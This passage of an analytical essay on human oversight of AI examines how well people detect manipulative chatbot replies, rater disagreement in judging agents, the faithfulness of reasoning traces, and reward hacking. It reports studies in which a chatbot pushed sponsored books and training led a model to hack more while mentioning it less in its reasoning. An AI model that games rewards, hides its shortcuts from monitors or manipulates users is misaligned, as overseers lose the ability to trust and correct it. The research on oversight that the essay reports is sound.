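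It is also unclear how many of these choices were mistakes. Roughly a third of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead, whether or not the chatbot had pushed it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The chatbot may have changed what people wanted, as the opinionated writing assistants did. If so, we can't tell from their satisfaction whether the chatbot served them well.

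People did much better in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven kinds of manipulative reply. The researchers showed 34 young adults pairs of replies to the same message, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. How often people recognised the manipulation depended on its kind:

| Manipulative reply | People who recognised it (of 34) |
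|---|---|
| Recommended particular brands without being asked | 31 |
| Turned sexual during role-play with a child | 31 |
| Claimed to be a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padded a simple answer | 19 |
| Flattered the user | 17 |
| Drew on sources the user couldn't identify | 15 |

People easily recognised replies that broke a strong social rule or had an obvious agenda. They often missed flattery and padding because these looked like ordinary politeness or thoroughness. The reasons given for the hiring edits look similarly ordinary.

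In Shi and colleagues' study, 91 percent of people recognised unrequested product recommendations, but only 22 percent of those who talked to Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. This could be because Shi and colleagues' brand reply listed products to someone who had only asked about bedroom lighting, and because they asked people about manipulation after every pair. Shi and colleagues don't report how often people called the neutral reply manipulative, so some of the difference may come from people being ready to object.

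But the neutral reply probably also helped, by showing what the other one had left out. One participant found an AI's praise for stopping medication "heart-warming", then felt deceived after reading the reply that suggested seeing a doctor. Someone overseeing the hiring policy might benefit in the same way from a second draft by an AI instructed to protect carers.

Participants in both studies saw only what the AI said to the user. The results show that people can miss steering in finished replies, but they do not show whether people would catch more of it by reading the AI's reasoning.

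### When reviewers disagree about the answer

To measure how many value errors people catch, an experimenter needs a list of what counts as one. Im (2026) reports in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* how hard it was to draw up such a list. Im and a colleague separately judged 120 recordings of AI agents handling customer requests for an airline and a shop. Both had the relevant policy document, the whole conversation and a record of the agent's changes to the database.

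The raters initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65 percent of cases. After they met to settle the criteria and judged compliance again, they agreed in 74 percent, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at 0.306. The last column of the table is derived from the other two columns.

| What they judged | Agreement | κ | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent handled the request correctly | 84% | 0.686 | 50% |
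| Whether it was right to change data or leave it alone | 75% | 0.477 | 52% |
| Whether it followed the policy (after the meeting) | 74% | 0.306 | 63% |

The low κ for policy exaggerates the difference from the row above it. The two raters agreed about equally often on both questions, but they rated most conversations compliant with policy, which raised the agreement expected by chance. The κ is still poor for two people from the same company reading the same rules, and is about as low as the κ of 0.34 for reasoning behind correct answers in mathematics.

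Disagreement like this can badly distort a measured hit rate. Suppose 20 of 200 texts are truly flawed, and whoever writes the answer key misjudges 15 percent of both the flawed and the sound texts. Two such people, making independent mistakes, would agree about as often as Im and the colleague did on policy. The key would list 44 texts as flawed, made up of 17 of the flawed texts and 27 of the 180 sound ones. A perfect overseer would flag all 20 flawed texts, but only 17 would match the key, so the measured hit rate would be 17 in 44, or 39 percent. The other three would count as false alarms.

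An experiment that compared two views with this key would mostly underestimate the difference between them. It could also favour one view if the key's writers had used that view, because overseers who saw the same material might share their blind spots. Keeping only the texts everyone agrees on would give a cleaner key but remove the borderline cases, where an overseer may need the most help.

Whether people appear to catch errors better from the steps or from the final result can also depend on the standard used. At their meeting, Im and the colleague chose to count a conversation as compliant if its final result was compliant, even if the agent had broken a rule earlier and then corrected the breach. By that standard, an overseer who reads the steps and objects to the corrected breach raises a false alarm. If the breach counted as an error, an overseer who saw only the final result would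 probably miss it.

Giving reviewers the written policy doesn't guarantee better judgment either. Im also had AI models review the recordings with and without the policy. Without it, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 34 of the 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and 11 of the 55 that were right in every respect. With the policy, it rejected 51 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones. The policy made the model much readier to object but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones (d′ was about 1.2 both times, while the criterion fell from about 0.2 to −1.2). People may respond differently, but a manager who sees the company's principle beside every edit might also object to more edits without judging them any better.

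The law has no fixed test for whether a decision is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a supplier of hiring software whose own test requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the most successful group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, and the system fails by one invitation. An overseer might still reasonably judge the selection fair. Under Article 14, the overseer would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics, and wouldn't have to accept the supplier's threshold. Automation bias is hard to prove in court for a similar reason, since showing that an overseer was wrong to follow the AI requires first establishing what the right decision would have been.

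## Whether the steps shown are the steps that produced the output

An overseer can learn from a written policy what the AI should have considered, but has to rely on the steps shown to find out what it did consider. Those steps may not be the ones that produced the work, and faithfulness is the degree to which they are. It is separate from correctness, since an AI could write a flawless argument for a policy it chose for some other reason.

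### Records and accounts

Some steps are records, which software makes of what happened. Others are accounts, in which the AI describes what it did or why.

A diff shows what changed between two versions of a text, but it can't confirm why. If the AI deletes the paragraph inviting applicants to explain career gaps, the diff shows the deletion whether or not the AI mentions it. If the AI explains that the deletion lets the panel see fewer personal details, a manager can't be sure that this was the actual reason. A diff also misses anything added and then removed between the versions it compares. If the AI added a rule against career breaks, based the scoring sheet on it and then removed the rule, a diff of the first and last texts wouldn't show it.

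An action trace can be a record logged by the software running the agent, or an account the agent writes of what it did. Even a record may leave things out. For example, a log of every file the agent opens might show that it opened last year's applicant data, but not which rows it used. A display can also make an account look like a record, as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist did.

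A reasoning trace can affect a language model's answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes its answer one piece at a time and works from all the text so far, including the trace. But the model also does a great deal of computation that it never writes down, so the trace, though an exact record of what the model wrote, is only an account of why it gave its answer.

### Telling which sentences mattered

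Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving 15 easy arithmetic problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the later one again. Sentence sₖ influences sentence sₜ if

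M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without sₖ)

Here q is the problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The researchers removed randomness from the model's choice of words, so only the deletion could cause a difference. Another model rated the similarity of the two results from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

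Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and, as a hint, the beginning of what the model wrote instead when one earlier sentence was deleted. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences had changed the target sentence when deleted.

One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting a more obvious choice, an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, changed nothing, probably because the model could still get the distance from the problem.

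Participants chose the correct sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best score was 48 percent, even though high scorers earned a bonus. People who spent longer on a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40 percent of the time.

The average combines results that differed widely between the models. People were right 37.8 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent for Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. Each model supplied only about 25 questions, so the choice of questions may explain part of the gap.

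The experiment measured how deleting a sentence affected the next sentence, not the final answer. Without "let me break this down", the model started somewhere else, but it may have reached the 60 metres a sentence later. Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss an influence that two sentences share, because the model can still rely on the sentence that remains. Readers can judge whether a step is correct without knowing whether it mattered, as Lim and colleagues' participants did.

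The result is still a reason for caution about value errors. Suppose the trace behind the hiring policy contains the sentence "I should make sure this is fair to carers." A manager would naturally conclude that the AI had weighed carers' interests, but it might have made the same six edits without that sentence. Someone could test this by deleting the sentence and having the AI write the edits again. Levy and colleagues recommend this kind of investigation instead of taking traces at face value.

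### Training that changes what the reasoning reveals

In that experiment, readers missed influences that were in the text, but a model can also leave them out. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how training scores the work instead of doing the task properly. It is a kind of value error because the work serves the score and not the user. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls reward hacking implicit when the model writes plausible reasoning that conceals it.

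Training can encourage a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

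If the signs of hacking rose in line with the number of hacks, the figures work out like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacking had grown by about a quarter, but an overseer who counted hacking-related terms would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. On this estimate, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only a tenth, so much of the drop in terms must have come from something else, perhaps vaguer wording or fewer passages in which the model considered a hack and decided against it.

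Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop, though the effect could differ in size in other models.

Even after such training, reasoning that mentions no hack is some evidence that the work contains none. Suppose one piece of work in ten contains a hack, sound work never mentions one, and the overseer notices every mention. With Google's starting figure for unmentioned hacks, work whose reasoning mentions no hack would have a 1.2 percent chance of containing one. With the final figure, the chance would be 3.9 percent, which is three times as high but still well below the 10 percent risk for an overseer who sees no reasoning.

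The same could happen when an overseer's approvals also train the AI. If managers object whenever the reasoning mentions a burden on carers, the AI could learn to stop mentioning it and keep making the same edits, though a diff would still show every edit.

Models that score reasoning steps can also reward length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such models giving longer steps higher marks even when the logic is the same. An AI trained on those marks could learn to pad its steps, which would give the overseer more to read.

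Developers can avoid putting direct pressure on the reasoning by leaving it out of the scoring, but habits rewarded in the answers may still spread to it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an example from training on creative writing with a reward model, which usually ignores the reasoning. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent. That habit is harmless, but a habit of presenting every choice in a good light might spread the same way.

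### What a model can leave unwritten

A model has to write out its reasoning only when the task is too hard to do without it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studied hacks simple enough to carry out without writing anything down, so whether a model mentioned them depended on its tendencies. The models that hacked were often inconsistent about mentioning it, and generally did so only in passing. Many value errors are probably similar. A model can delete a paragraph or move an interview to the evening without working anything out in writing, so its reasoning may not mention who is worse off as a result.

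OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which is some reassuring evidence that they can't easily manage what it reveals. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control than other models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. Weak control also doesn't rule out what happened in Google's run, where training changed the reasoning without anyone telling the model to hide anything.

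Models seem to be getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring models through their reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning. People may be able to read less of what drives such a model's answers.

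### Checking the work whatever led to it

But an overseer often doesn't need to know what produced the work. A mathematician can check a proof line by line even if its author guessed the result and found the steps afterwards. A reasoning trace can be useful in the same way, because the reader can test it as an argument about the output.

This works for some value errors. Suppose the manager reads in the trace that a 24-hour deadline is hard for someone looking after a child. The manager can confirm this by imagining such an applicant, and the point is just as useful if the AI ignored it when making the edit. The arguments for and against an answer in Palod and colleagues' experiment could help for the same reason, even if they didn't reflect how the AI reached its answer.

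But the case for the hiring policy, unlike a valid proof, can fail because of what it leaves out. So the manager depends on the AI's choice of reasons, and an AI with the wrong aim may choose badly. The manager could see that aim in a faithful trace, but an unfaithful one might list only the reasons that make the policy look good.

The AI's motive matters most when many outputs would be acceptable. A sponsored book chosen by Salvi and colleagues' chatbot might be good, but the problem was that a sponsor's interests had guided the choice. A trace that left out the sponsor would not help anyone discover this.

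The manager can reject the hiring policy for its effects without knowing the AI's motive. A rule requiring unbroken experience puts carers at a disadvantage whether the AI wanted to exclude them or just copied the rule from another company. But the motive affects what the manager should do next. Correcting the rule may be enough if the AI copied it. If the AI has learned to prefer applicants with no one to care for, it may put the same preference into the next policy in a form the manager doesn't recognise.

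Reviewers can look for an AI's motive in its instructions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models whose written instructions a program had improved by trial and error. Instructions that led to frequent hacking often described the hack in detail, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of the trained models. Salvi and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade, so anyone who read its instructions would have known its aim.

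A motive that a model picks up in training may not appear in any instructions. In that case, a company could change the suspected influence and see whether the output changes. For example, it could mark different books as sponsored and check whether the AI starts recommending them. This test doesn't depend on the AI's account of itself, but it takes many outputs, and a manager approving a single policy has only one output to examine.
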